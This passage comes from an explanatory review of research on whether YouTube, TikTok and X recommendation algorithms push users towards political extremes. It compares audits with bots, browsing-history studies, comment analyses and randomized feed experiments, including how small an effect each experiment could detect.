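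Disagreement over labels has affected how people describe these audits. In the 2022 preprint of their audit, Haroon and colleagues read Ledwich and Zaitsev's data as showing that 16% of pathways led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Since Ledwich and Zaitsev saw almost no recommendations of white identitarian or conspiracy channels, the two teams can hardly have meant the same thing by "extreme". In the preprint, Haroon's team also described YouTube's recommendations to the team's own sock puppets as "increasingly radical". In the published version, the team called the shifts in extremity small and unlikely to matter for democracy.

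### Bots that copy real users

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier sock puppets had watched far more concentrated extreme content than any real user does. Few people watch 100 very-right videos in a row and nothing else. The researchers also objected that earlier audits had no counterfactual. An account that follows recommendations may end up with biased videos, but the recommender is responsible only if the same user would have watched less biased videos without following them.

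Their bots copied real histories from a panel run by the ratings company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right viewing dominated only about 1% of the histories they drew from the panel. The researchers oversampled these, choosing 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones.

1. Four bots, logged in to separate accounts, watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, in the same order. YouTube then had identical evidence about all four.
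2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos in the real person's history.
3. The other three chose their next 60 videos by rule. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage.
4. The researchers subtracted the average partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the control's.

They call the difference "user preference", since it is the part of the real person's viewing that the recommender alone does not reproduce. A positive difference means the person watched more right-wing videos than the recommender would have selected. The partisanship scale has a standard deviation of 0.08, and videos more than two standard deviations from zero count as far left or far right.

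| Rule for choosing the next video | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random, from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random, from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

These gaps come from a regression that controls for the kinds of video in the first 60. Each extra far-right video among those 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It was small for centrists. Another experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

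The regression also included depth, the number of steps since the bots diverged, and its coefficient was zero to three decimal places. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as evidence that paths do not grow more extreme as people keep watching. But it shows only that the gap between the person and the recommender stayed constant, which would also be true if both became more extreme together. In their plots of individual bots, though, the rule-following bots trended towards less partisan videos.

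The study also looked at bursts, when someone watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier work had found that a burst predicts more far-right viewing later, which might mean the recommender overreacts to it. But after most bursts, the control bot watched more partisan videos than the rule-following bots did, although all had just watched the same burst. The better explanation is that a burst marks a change in what the person wants.

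### How quickly the recommender adapts to a change of interests

To test whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has lost interest in them, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switch to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage also became moderate on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there when the test ended, 90 videos after the switch. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos first, the sidebar changed just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

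During that lag, the gain is above 1 for the person who has changed, because the old recommendations are more extreme than their new position. The effect is brief in the sidebar. On the homepage it lasts longest for the people who watched the most, so it could matter for someone trying to leave a movement.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. It ran in early 2023, so it cannot show how YouTube behaved before the 2019 changes. The bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, the data excluded phone use, and every video on a channel got the same score.

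The control bot also copies a person who was using YouTube with recommendations on, so the subtraction does not show what that person would have watched without them. Suppose that three of the 30 videos in a sidebar come from far-right channels. A bot that picks at random would choose one of them 10% of the time, while a committed viewer might choose one every time. The subtraction attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preference, although the recommender supplied all three videos and might have helped form that preference years earlier.

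### Why one audit found bias and another found moderation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a far-right viewer picks far-right videos 80% of the time. The recommender would pick them 50% of the time if it chose for the same account, and 5% of the time if it chose for a centrist's account. Haroon and colleagues are right that this recommender is biased towards the user's politics, because they in effect compare the 50% with the 5%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues are also right that it has a moderating effect, because they compare the 50% with the 80%.

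A recommender that follows a user's politics only part of the way has a gain between 0 and 1. Haroon and colleagues come close to measuring this gain directly. They fitted a line to the slant of homepage recommendations against the slant of the videos each account had trained on, and its slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight. They present these slopes as evidence of congeniality because they are above 0. The slopes are also well below 1, so the typical account was recommended videos less slanted than those it had trained on.

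That comparison is somewhat biased towards finding moderation, because an account trained only on very-right videos can be recommended little that is more extreme. Accounts trained on the milder left and right bands could have been recommended more extreme videos, so a slope above 1 was possible for them.

A gain of about a half is evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations alone carry people to extremes. It is compatible with the worry that the site reliably supplies far-right videos to people who already want them. Those viewers would have chosen even more of these videos, but that will not reassure anyone who thinks a platform should stop serving them to its most committed viewers.

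### Real users told what to click

Even a good copy of a person's history lacks whatever else YouTube knows about them. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues therefore used real accounts in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026). In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 American YouTube users, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded what the site recommended to them. Each person started from one of 24 videos on political and non-political topics, chosen at random. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the second one.

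Comparing the two groups separates the system's contribution from the user's, much as the bots did. Among people who chose for themselves, Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than others, but the difference disappeared among those who followed a rule. Brown and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are in mild echo chambers, mainly of their own making.

Four years before, in an earlier version titled *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), they had reached a different conclusion, that the algorithm itself pushes real users into mild echo chambers. All 527 people in that version followed rules. Without a comparison group that chose freely, the team could see a small difference between liberals' and conservatives' recommendations but could not measure what choice would add.

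Rabbit holes turned up in both groups. The ideology of the video on screen strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations, and most of the influence came from the last two videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similarly short memory in the sidebar. This short memory also shows how a rabbit hole can exist without a radicalization pathway, because a system that responds mainly to the last two videos will stay on a subject for as long as the user does and has no tendency to recommend more extreme videos.

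Brown and colleagues found no radicalization pathways on average. Recommendations became narrower, but not more extreme in the direction of the user's own politics. They moved towards moderately conservative videos whatever the user's party.

The average could hide a few people with very different experiences, so the team also inspected the path of each of the 527 people in the earlier version. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* reports that 14 people, about 3%, ended up with a narrow range of recommendations further from the centre than 95% of all recommendations in the study. On a site as large as YouTube, 3% would be a great many people, but the figure does not estimate how many ordinary users get such recommendations, because the participants were following a rule for 20 steps from a video somebody else had chosen. The threshold is also relative, so some videos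 would lie beyond it even if the whole catalogue were mild.

### The pull towards conservative videos

Haroon and colleagues saw a similar pull. The first video on their centrist accounts' homepages was right or very-right 44% of the time and centrist only 30% of the time. When they trained about thirty accounts on equal amounts of very-left and very-right material, the homepages still leaned heavily to the right.

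This differs from radicalization as Tufekci described it. In the gain model, a liberal and a conservative would move in opposite directions, but here everyone moves towards the same place, and a liberal who follows the recommendations crosses the centre on the way. The cause is unknown. Brown and colleagues noted earlier that YouTube's library may contain more conservative videos, in which case a neutral recommender would produce the same pull. A summary of the 2026 article, *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), mentions another possibility, that conservative videos attract more views, watch time or likes.

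The result may also not hold for other periods or other users. Brown and colleagues collected their data during a presidential election campaign, in a single session per person, from a sample that was not nationally representative.

### Short video

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one video after another, so users signal interest mostly by watching or skipping instead of choosing from a list. This makes it harder to train an automated account to appear partisan. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but their feeds did not become meaningfully political. The researchers had to make the accounts search for partisan channels as well. An auditor who did not check whether the feeds had become political could easily conclude that TikTok does not personalize politics, when TikTok had never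 identified the accounts as partisan.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, used more active accounts. They simulated 68 American users and had GPT-4.1 judge every video from its description and audio transcript. The accounts watched videos that matched their assigned interest to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. Each account first searched for and watched 25 videos on its topic, and most then spent about an hour a day on the feed for 15 days.

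The topics were American politics, vaccines, climate change and the flat earth, with cooking as a neutral comparison. When accounts started with both cooking and a contested topic, cooking videos came to fill almost the whole feed. Other accounts started with only the contested topic but also watched and liked any cooking videos that came up. Over the 15 days, the eight politics accounts received 5,117 political videos. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Political videos stayed at around 60% to 80% of the feed, while cooking videos gradually displaced those on the other topics.

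Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because vaccine hashtags are about as popular as those about American politics. TikTok may be suppressing topics that attract misinformation. Whatever the cause, the result was nearly the opposite of a rabbit hole, since an account that had shown interest only in anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days.

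Accounts that followed one side of American politics kept getting mostly videos from that side, with no drift in either direction. This is evidence of an echo chamber, but the audit did not test for a radicalization pathway in the strict sense, because the language model sorted political videos into right-wing and left-wing without measuring how extreme they were. A feed that moved from tax cuts to white nationalism would have counted as right-wing throughout.

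In January 2026, four further accounts watched both sides equally. About 85% of their political videos were left-leaning at the start and about 90% after nine days. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found the opposite lean in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Their accounts watched about 394,000 videos in 323 experiments between April and November 2024. Accounts trained on Republican content got about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, while the Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing party.

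Pecher and colleagues suggest that national events may explain their result. Much of the 2024 skew came from videos attacking the other party, so one explanation that fits both audits is that attacks on whoever holds the White House do well. Neither team tested this. The reversal is a good reason not to treat a feed's political lean in any single year as a fixed property of its algorithm.

Most audits of TikTok, including Pecher and colleagues', have used its website, though people mostly know it as a phone app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a way to audit the app and to clone a trained account, so that two copies with the same history can receive different treatment. The study uses the clones to test controls such as the "Not Interested" button. Like the copied histories on YouTube, cloning gives auditors a proper comparison. They could also use it to measure how much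 a single like or a minute of watching changes later recommendations.

### What the accounts choose and what people believe

An auditor's rule for clicking can affect the result as much as the recommender does. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' experiment, with the same person, history and platform, the gap between the person and the bot was three times as large when the bot chose from the homepage as when it chose at random from the sidebar.

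Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they have no data on what real users click. They still suggest that problematic recommendations may start a cycle of radicalizing exposure, arguing that 70% of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations and requires no further decision from the viewer. Mohan's 70% figure does not support this, because it does not measure how often people let autoplay continue to a channel they have never heard of.

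Audits record what a recommender offers, including the videos nobody watches. Viewing logs omit those videos, so they can't show whether a recommender never suggests extreme videos or its users ignore them. Auditors can tell these cases apart, and they can repeat a test with one thing changed. The evidence on the first link in the chain is therefore better than the evidence on most of the others.

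Audits do not measure the third link, a change in beliefs. Haroon and colleagues say that exposure to the videos in their audit could influence people over time, and they call for studies of actual users to test this. Brown and colleagues did study actual users, but their plug-in recorded recommendations. It could not show whether the 14 people whose paths ended in a narrow and extreme set of videos would have chosen to click on any of them, or what they thought of what they saw.

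## Records of what real people watched and were shown

The best-known evidence that real people moved towards extremism on YouTube comes from the comments under its videos, which, unlike viewing histories, are public. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 72 million comments by almost 6 million people on 349 channels, which they sorted into four groups. The alt-right channels promoted openly white nationalist ideas, such as a state for white people only. The alt-lite channels denied being white supremacist but entertained the same ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, including Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson, who discussed contentious subjects such as race and IQ. The fourth group, large media channels, served as a comparison.

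### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

The researchers identified people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. About 12% of those identified in 2017 had done so by 2018, most of them only once or twice, compared with around 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

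The 12% figure covers only people the team could still track a year later. The roughly 60,000 who moved were about 5% of the original group of 1.25 million.

People can comment on a video they disagree with, so Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 comments. Only five criticized the video, so it seems fair to treat most of these commenters as sympathizers. The researchers call their results strong evidence of radicalization on YouTube, but they also write that their work offers "little insight" into its causes.

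The recommender might have introduced these commenters to the alt-right. Or the creators might have, since they often appeared on one another's shows. Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, for example, and Benjamin debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Or the commenters might have held these views all along but had few alt-right videos to comment on. Four of the five most-viewed alt-right channels existed by 2013, but the alt-right channels published only a little over a fifth of their videos before 2016. A white nationalist with little else to watch in 2014 could easily have commented on alt-lite videos, and would have looked like a convert after later commenting on alt-right ones.

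The team's data on recommendations gave the first explanation little support. A simulated visitor who started at an alt-lite channel and followed five video recommendations reached the alt-right about once in 2,000 tries. When the visitor instead followed the related channels that YouTube then listed on channel pages, the rate was about once in 25. The team collected these recommendations in mid-2019 for a visitor with no viewing history, so they can't show what happened in earlier years. In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, the paper's lead author, Horta Ribeiro (2019), complained that the press consistently treated the paper as a study of "the algorithm", although its findings were mostly about people migrating between channels.

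The study also counted arrivals at the alt-right and not departures from it.

### Browsing histories from 2016 to 2019

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, measured movement in both directions. They used four years of desktop browsing by 309,813 Americans on a Nielsen panel. They later took histories for their bots from more recent data from the same source. Each month they grouped the people who watched political channels by the type they watched most. One type, "anti-woke", covers the Intellectual Dark Web and other critics of progressive politics.

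From one month to the next, 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved to the anti-woke one. This is hard to reconcile with a one-way pipeline. But these are percentages of each group, and the anti-woke group grew much larger than the far-right one, so the numbers of people moving each way may have been closer to equal.

Regular far-right viewers made up about 0.05% of the panel's YouTube users in a given month, and the group shrank slightly after a peak at the end of 2016. But the share of all YouTube viewing time spent on far-right videos rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The researchers estimate that 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video in an average month.

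To find out how people reached these videos, the team looked at the page each person had visited just before. For far-right videos, that page was outside YouTube 41% of the time, another YouTube video 36%, the YouTube homepage 8%, and a search 6%. Among the right-wing and far-right videos that people reached directly from a news site, about half followed a visit to a right-wing or far-right site, such as Breitbart or Infowars.

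Hosseinmardi and colleagues count the homepage among the routes that bypass recommendations. Since YouTube fills its homepage with recommendations, it makes more sense to add the homepage's 8% of far-right views to the 36% counted under recommendations. Recommendations could then account for up to about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for mainstream left-wing channels. The ceiling may be somewhat higher, because the method misattributes some videos that autoplay started in a background tab.

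The team also tested whether people drift towards extremes as they keep watching. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos appeared at about the same rate throughout, and slightly more often near the start. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of political videos of every type. This is good evidence against rapid drift in one evening. However, 80% of sessions were only one video long, and someone who found one new channel a month through the homepage could drift far towards extremes in a year without affecting the results of this test.

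People in the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their tastes to YouTube from elsewhere. That seems likely, but YouTube could also have introduced some of the group to those websites. The histories can't rule this out because they record what people watched, not what YouTube offered them.

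### What YouTube offered people in 2020

Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans use a browser extension from 21 July to 31 December 2020. The extension logged their browsing and saved a copy of each YouTube video page they visited, including the recommendations on it. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed resentment about race or gender, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

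Chen and colleagues labelled channels by merging lists from earlier researchers and monitoring groups. The 290 extremist channels, most of them far-right, included those of David Duke and Stefan Molyneux. The 322 "alternative" channels were more varied, and they report that Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Over the whole period, 15.4% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones. In a sample of this size, 0.6% is about seven people, so the estimate is rough, with a margin of error that extends to 4.6%.

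These heavy viewers had mostly subscribed to the channels they watched. Of all views of extremist videos, 55% came from people who subscribed to the channel they were watching, and 85% came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Among participants who saw any extremist video, subscribers watched an average of 14.6 minutes a week, and everyone else watched about two seconds.

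YouTube rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos alongside other kinds of videos, which made up 96.4% of viewing. On the pages of extremist videos, however, 54% of recommendations were for extremist or alternative videos, and people who clicked on a recommendation there chose such a video 74% of the time. Viewers' choices were thus more extreme than the recommendations they were shown, a pattern that also appeared in later work with counterfactual bots.

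### Counting rabbit holes

Chen and colleagues then counted how often YouTube users fell into rabbit holes, as the popular story describes. They call an event a rabbit hole only if it meets four conditions, and such an event is closer to one step on a radicalization pathway than to the whole pathway. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Participants | Share of all video views |
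|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The new video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last one's | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

The step ended at an extremist channel for 1.0% of participants. These steps made up 0.002% of all views, which is around 20 views in the whole dataset, or about two for each person affected.

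These rates look negligible compared with everything people watch on YouTube, but less so given how many people use it. One per cent of American adults is more than 2 million people, and the study lasted only about five months. But one or two videos is little exposure, and the count does not measure whether anyone agreed with what they saw.

Chen and colleagues warn that their figures are a lower bound. The extension did not record viewing on phones or in browsers other than Chrome and Firefox, and outside researchers will always struggle to recruit the heaviest viewers of fringe material. The expert lists must have missed some extremist channels, so the study counted them as ordinary. The definition also stops counting recommendations of alternative channels once someone subscribes to one, even if a recommendation led them to it. Yet a feedback loop would continue through those later recommendations.

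Hostile sexism, a survey measure of resentment towards women that most participants had completed in 2018, was the best predictor of who watched these channels. The researchers' statistical model predicts about five seconds a week of extremist videos for someone with the lowest possible score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 minutes to nearly six hours. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not when the model included hostile sexism. Feelings towards Jews did not predict viewing.

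The resentment came before the viewing, but YouTube might have contributed to it before the 2018 survey. The researchers therefore do not conclude that resentful people seek out extremist channels.

### Supply and demand

Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that far-right viewing could grow without a recommender converting anyone, because the audience already existed. Some people, many of them men, had lost work or become isolated, and held views that no television channel would broadcast. YouTube made it possible for one person with a webcam to serve them, since an hour of livestream can take one person an hour to make, while an hour of television takes a team. Recommendations still matter in their account because they help the audience and the creator find each other, but they don't create the audience's taste for these views.

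Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels. Views of alt-lite and alt-right videos rose from 2013 to 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, although these creators were uploading more than before. Mainstream conservative channels kept growing or held steady. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched far-right videos only because nothing closer to their own views was available, and left when conservative creators began to offer it. They stress that the decline began well before YouTube demoted borderline content in January 2019.

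That timing helps Munger and Phillips less than it appears to, because 2017 is also when YouTube says it cut views of supremacist videos by 80% by limiting recommendations of them. If YouTube is right, recommendations had been supplying most of those views, which counts against a theory that puts the audience's own demand first. It would not show that the recommendations changed anyone's mind, because the viewers they reached might have agreed already. Munger and Phillips do allow that unannounced changes to the algorithm could have hurt the far right before 2019.

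Horta Ribeiro had two objections to an early version of the paper. First, YouTube had banned several leading alt-right channels, including the first, third and fifth most viewed in his own data, so the bans could look like a loss of interest in a study of the surviving channels. Second, he doubted that a hidden audience could explain the migration he and his colleagues had found, in which people seemed to become more extreme over time.

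The first objection has some merit. When Munger and Phillips rechecked the channels in their sample in May 2020, 10% of the alt-right videos had disappeared, compared with 1% of the conservative ones. Older conservative videos had also since gained so many views that the original trends were hard to see. YouTube reports how many views a video has but not when people watched it, so any history built from these totals is uncertain.

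His second objection is weaker, because a supply-and-demand account can explain much of the migration. If people with extreme views watched milder channels only until the alt-right began publishing more, they would have commented in the order that Ribeiro and colleagues found. The comments can't distinguish this account from conversion, because they don't show whether people's beliefs changed. Converts would have changed their answers to survey questions about race between their first alt-lite comment and their first alt-right one, while people who had been waiting for more extreme channels would have given the same answers throughout.

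### Creators who follow their audiences

The supply side can also have its own feedback loop. A recommender can't offer anything more extreme than the most extreme video in its catalogue, but creators add videos every day and can see how each one performs. This kind of audience measurement is central to Munger's theory in *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024). Creators see likes, views and comments whether or not they want to, and many adapt. In the book's abstract, Munger describes radicalization as the result of audiences and creators "radicalizing each other".

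Suppose a creator's viewers average 0.5 on a scale from the political centre (0) to the far right (1), while those who comment average 0.7. These numbers are invented. A creator who tries to please the commenters will move further right. Some of the milder viewers then leave, which raises the average of those who remain, and the next round of comments comes from people further to the right. The feedback loop has a gain above 1 even if the recommender only matches each viewer's existing taste.

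The way creators are paid strengthens the effect. Munger and Phillips describe how YouTube creators live partly on donations, through monthly crowdfunding or "super chats", which are payments fans make to have a message read out during a livestream. Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from crowdfunding before he closed his account. When YouTube stopped running ads on many political videos, it pushed these creators towards donations, which made them depend less on the size of their audience and more on their keenest fans.

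Some evidence is consistent with audiences influencing what creators make. In Ribeiro and colleagues' data, alt-right channels drew more comments per view than the other groups, so their creators heard from their keenest viewers more often. One of the most popular alt-right channels, "The Golden One", began with videos about exercise and video games and took up politics later. But one channel's history does not show that its audience caused the change, since a creator's views can change for other reasons.

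In *Social Data Research Fellowship*, a research plan published by the Social Science Research Council, Munger proposed a direct test of whether the comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later ones. The answer matters for policy because a platform has to demote or ban extremist creators if most are ideologues, but if they are after money, it would be enough to stop paying for extremist videos. Even a clear correlation would not by itself show that commenters influence creators, since both react to the same news. Munger reports in his book that some types of producer respond to their audiences much more than others do.

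### Arguments on X

Records from other platforms suggest a different kind of loop. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what people care about with what X, formerly Twitter, showed them (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users answered a survey about their values and installed an extension that captured their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they followed, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. A language model rated the posts on 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others.

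*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted were more likely to conflict with those values than to match them. This held for both parties but was stronger for Democrats.

The researchers think arguments are the reason. Over the following 24 hours, they recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched the person's values. The posts people replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm gives them a lot of weight. A user who argues with a post may therefore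 be shown more posts like it. The paper, as Gault quotes it, calls the result "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment".

The mismatch between values and feeds is well supported, but the loop is still a hypothesis. Showing it would require following the same people for weeks and checking whether their feeds changed after they replied. In this study, the researchers collected the feeds first and the replies afterwards. In an article that Fast Company Middle East republished, the researchers go further and call it a "smoking gun" that people's feeds reflect the values of the posts they have replied to. But people can reply only to posts they see, so the feed could be shaping the replies instead.

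Popularity may explain part of the difference between the parties. Posts that did well across the whole platform tended to fit Republican values, so a feed that favoured popular posts would clash with Democrats' values whether or not they argued with anyone. Popularity would not explain why Republicans also got posts that clashed with their own values.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had changed its system and that recommendations of enraging posts had fallen by an order of magnitude since the results came out, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

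If the loop is real, the system responds to users by showing them views from the other side, which is the opposite of an echo chamber. This would draw people towards the centre if they move towards whatever they see, as the gain formula assumes. But someone angry enough to reply to a view may move away from it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed in their simulation. Epstein and colleagues did not measure beliefs or extremity, and a post in praise of tradition can clash with a reader's values without being extreme.

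### The missing evidence from before 2019

None of these records shows what YouTube was recommending to real people when Tufekci and others made their claims. The comments go back to 2006 and the browsing histories to 2016, but neither includes the recommendations people were shown. Chen and colleagues captured recommendations, but did so a year and a half after YouTube began demoting borderline videos.

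We can't tell from the later records whether YouTube radicalized people earlier, because someone it had already radicalized would look the same as someone who had always held those views. A man might have watched gaming videos in 2016, clicked on a recommended rant about feminists, and subscribed to the channel. If he scored high on hostile sexism by 2018 and went straight to the channel's page every evening by 2020, he would appear in Chen and colleagues' data as a resentful subscriber who seeks out extremist videos without the algorithm's help. He would also lower the count of new rabbit holes, because he would already subscribe to the channels that a recommendation might have led him to.

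Chen and colleagues make this point themselves, and Horta Ribeiro said something similar about his own study. He wrote that it had not found positive evidence of a strong role for the algorithm, but that this did not show the algorithm had no effect.

In the browsing histories, the group of regular far-right viewers shrank slightly between 2016 and 2018. If recommendations had been turning large numbers of people into regular far-right viewers, the group should have grown, unless others were leaving just as fast. Mass conversion to far-right channels in those years is therefore unlikely, at least among people watching on a desktop computer.

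This evidence doesn't rule out smaller or earlier effects. Recommendations could have built most of the far-right audience before 2016, when the records begin, or converted a few thousand people a year while similar numbers left. They could also have helped the anti-woke channels, whose share of all viewing more than tripled between 2016 and 2019. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need YouTube's own logs from the period, matched to some measure of what viewers believed before they clicked.

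## Experiments that changed people's feeds, and how to read their null findings

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two feeds. Both groups then start with about the same mix of beliefs, so a later difference between them comes from either the feeds or chance. Most of these experiments have changed what people watched or read without detectably changing their political attitudes, though two experiments on X did shift attitudes. How reassuring the null results are depends on how small an effect each experiment could have detected and how much it changed what people saw.

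### A replica of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three of their four experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a video. They then chose each following video from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched and two that took the other side. The rest got three on the same side and one on the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

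People in the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample always began with a video from their own side. Moderates began with a video from a randomly chosen side.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced recommendations, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when their recommendations were slanted. In another, slanted recommendations reduced viewing by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video.

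The recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes. Liu and colleagues scored each person's opinion of the policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the third experiment, slanted recommendations raised conservatives' scores by 0.03 and the scores of moderates who had begun with a conservative video by 0.05. The other comparisons showed no significant effect on policy opinions. The recommendations also had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

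The treatment changed little of what people watched. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 12 points amounts to about half a video, and the liberals' 6 points to about a quarter of one. The choice of first video made a larger difference to what moderates saw. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly but detectably more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The survey could therefore detect persuasion, so the null finding mostly shows that swapping half a video in one sitting does little to change people's opinions.

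The fourth experiment came closer to testing Tufekci's claim. Its 1,032 participants were each assigned a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates did move towards the side their videos took, whether or not the videos escalated.

For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues did not use videos about white nationalism or vaccine scepticism, the subjects that worry people most. Their recommendations came from YouTube but were not based on each viewer's history. An earlier version, Liu, Baum and colleagues' *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), mentions that the team surveyed people again about a week later in two of the experiments, but did not analyse the answers because the immediate effects were so small. They would therefore have missed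 any delayed effect.

### How small an effect an experiment can detect

Two groups of people will always differ a little by chance, and a small effect is hard to tell apart from that. Researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. With n people in each group, the smallest effect that an experiment will reliably detect is about

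2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. "Reliably" means that the experiment has an 80% chance of finding the effect, while accepting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| People in each group | Smallest average effect reliably detected | Share of people who would have to shift by a full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 157,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

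Suppose a feed has no effect on 99% of people and shifts the other 1% by a full standard deviation. The average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. With 1,000 per group, the researchers would almost certainly report no effect, even though the same feed would change a million people on a platform with 100 million users.

One way to detect rare effects with far fewer people is to recruit those most at risk, since a very small share of users do most of the extremist viewing. If 20% of recruits would shift by a full standard deviation, the average would shift by 0.2 standard deviations, and about 400 people per group would be enough to detect that.

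Researchers can also count the people who hold an extreme belief instead of comparing averages. If the feed raised that share from 0.5% to 1.5%, about 1,550 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, even though the feed has again changed only 1% of people. This works only if researchers know in advance which belief to ask about and few people already hold it. The large experiments on feeds mostly compared averages among broad samples of users.

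A finished experiment's confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, shows which effects it has ruled out. For conservatives in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, the interval for the effect of slanted recommendations reached up to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. They point out that the average would shift this much if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question. But it would shift just as much if 8% moved two steps, which would be a considerable change for those people.

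The experiment with escalating videos was the most direct test of a radicalization pathway, but it was also the smallest of the four, which made it one of the least sensitive. If its liberal, moderate and conservative groups were of equal size, about 170 liberals watched each kind of sequence. The smallest effect that groups of that size could detect is about 0.3 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers.

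### Nudging YouTube towards the news

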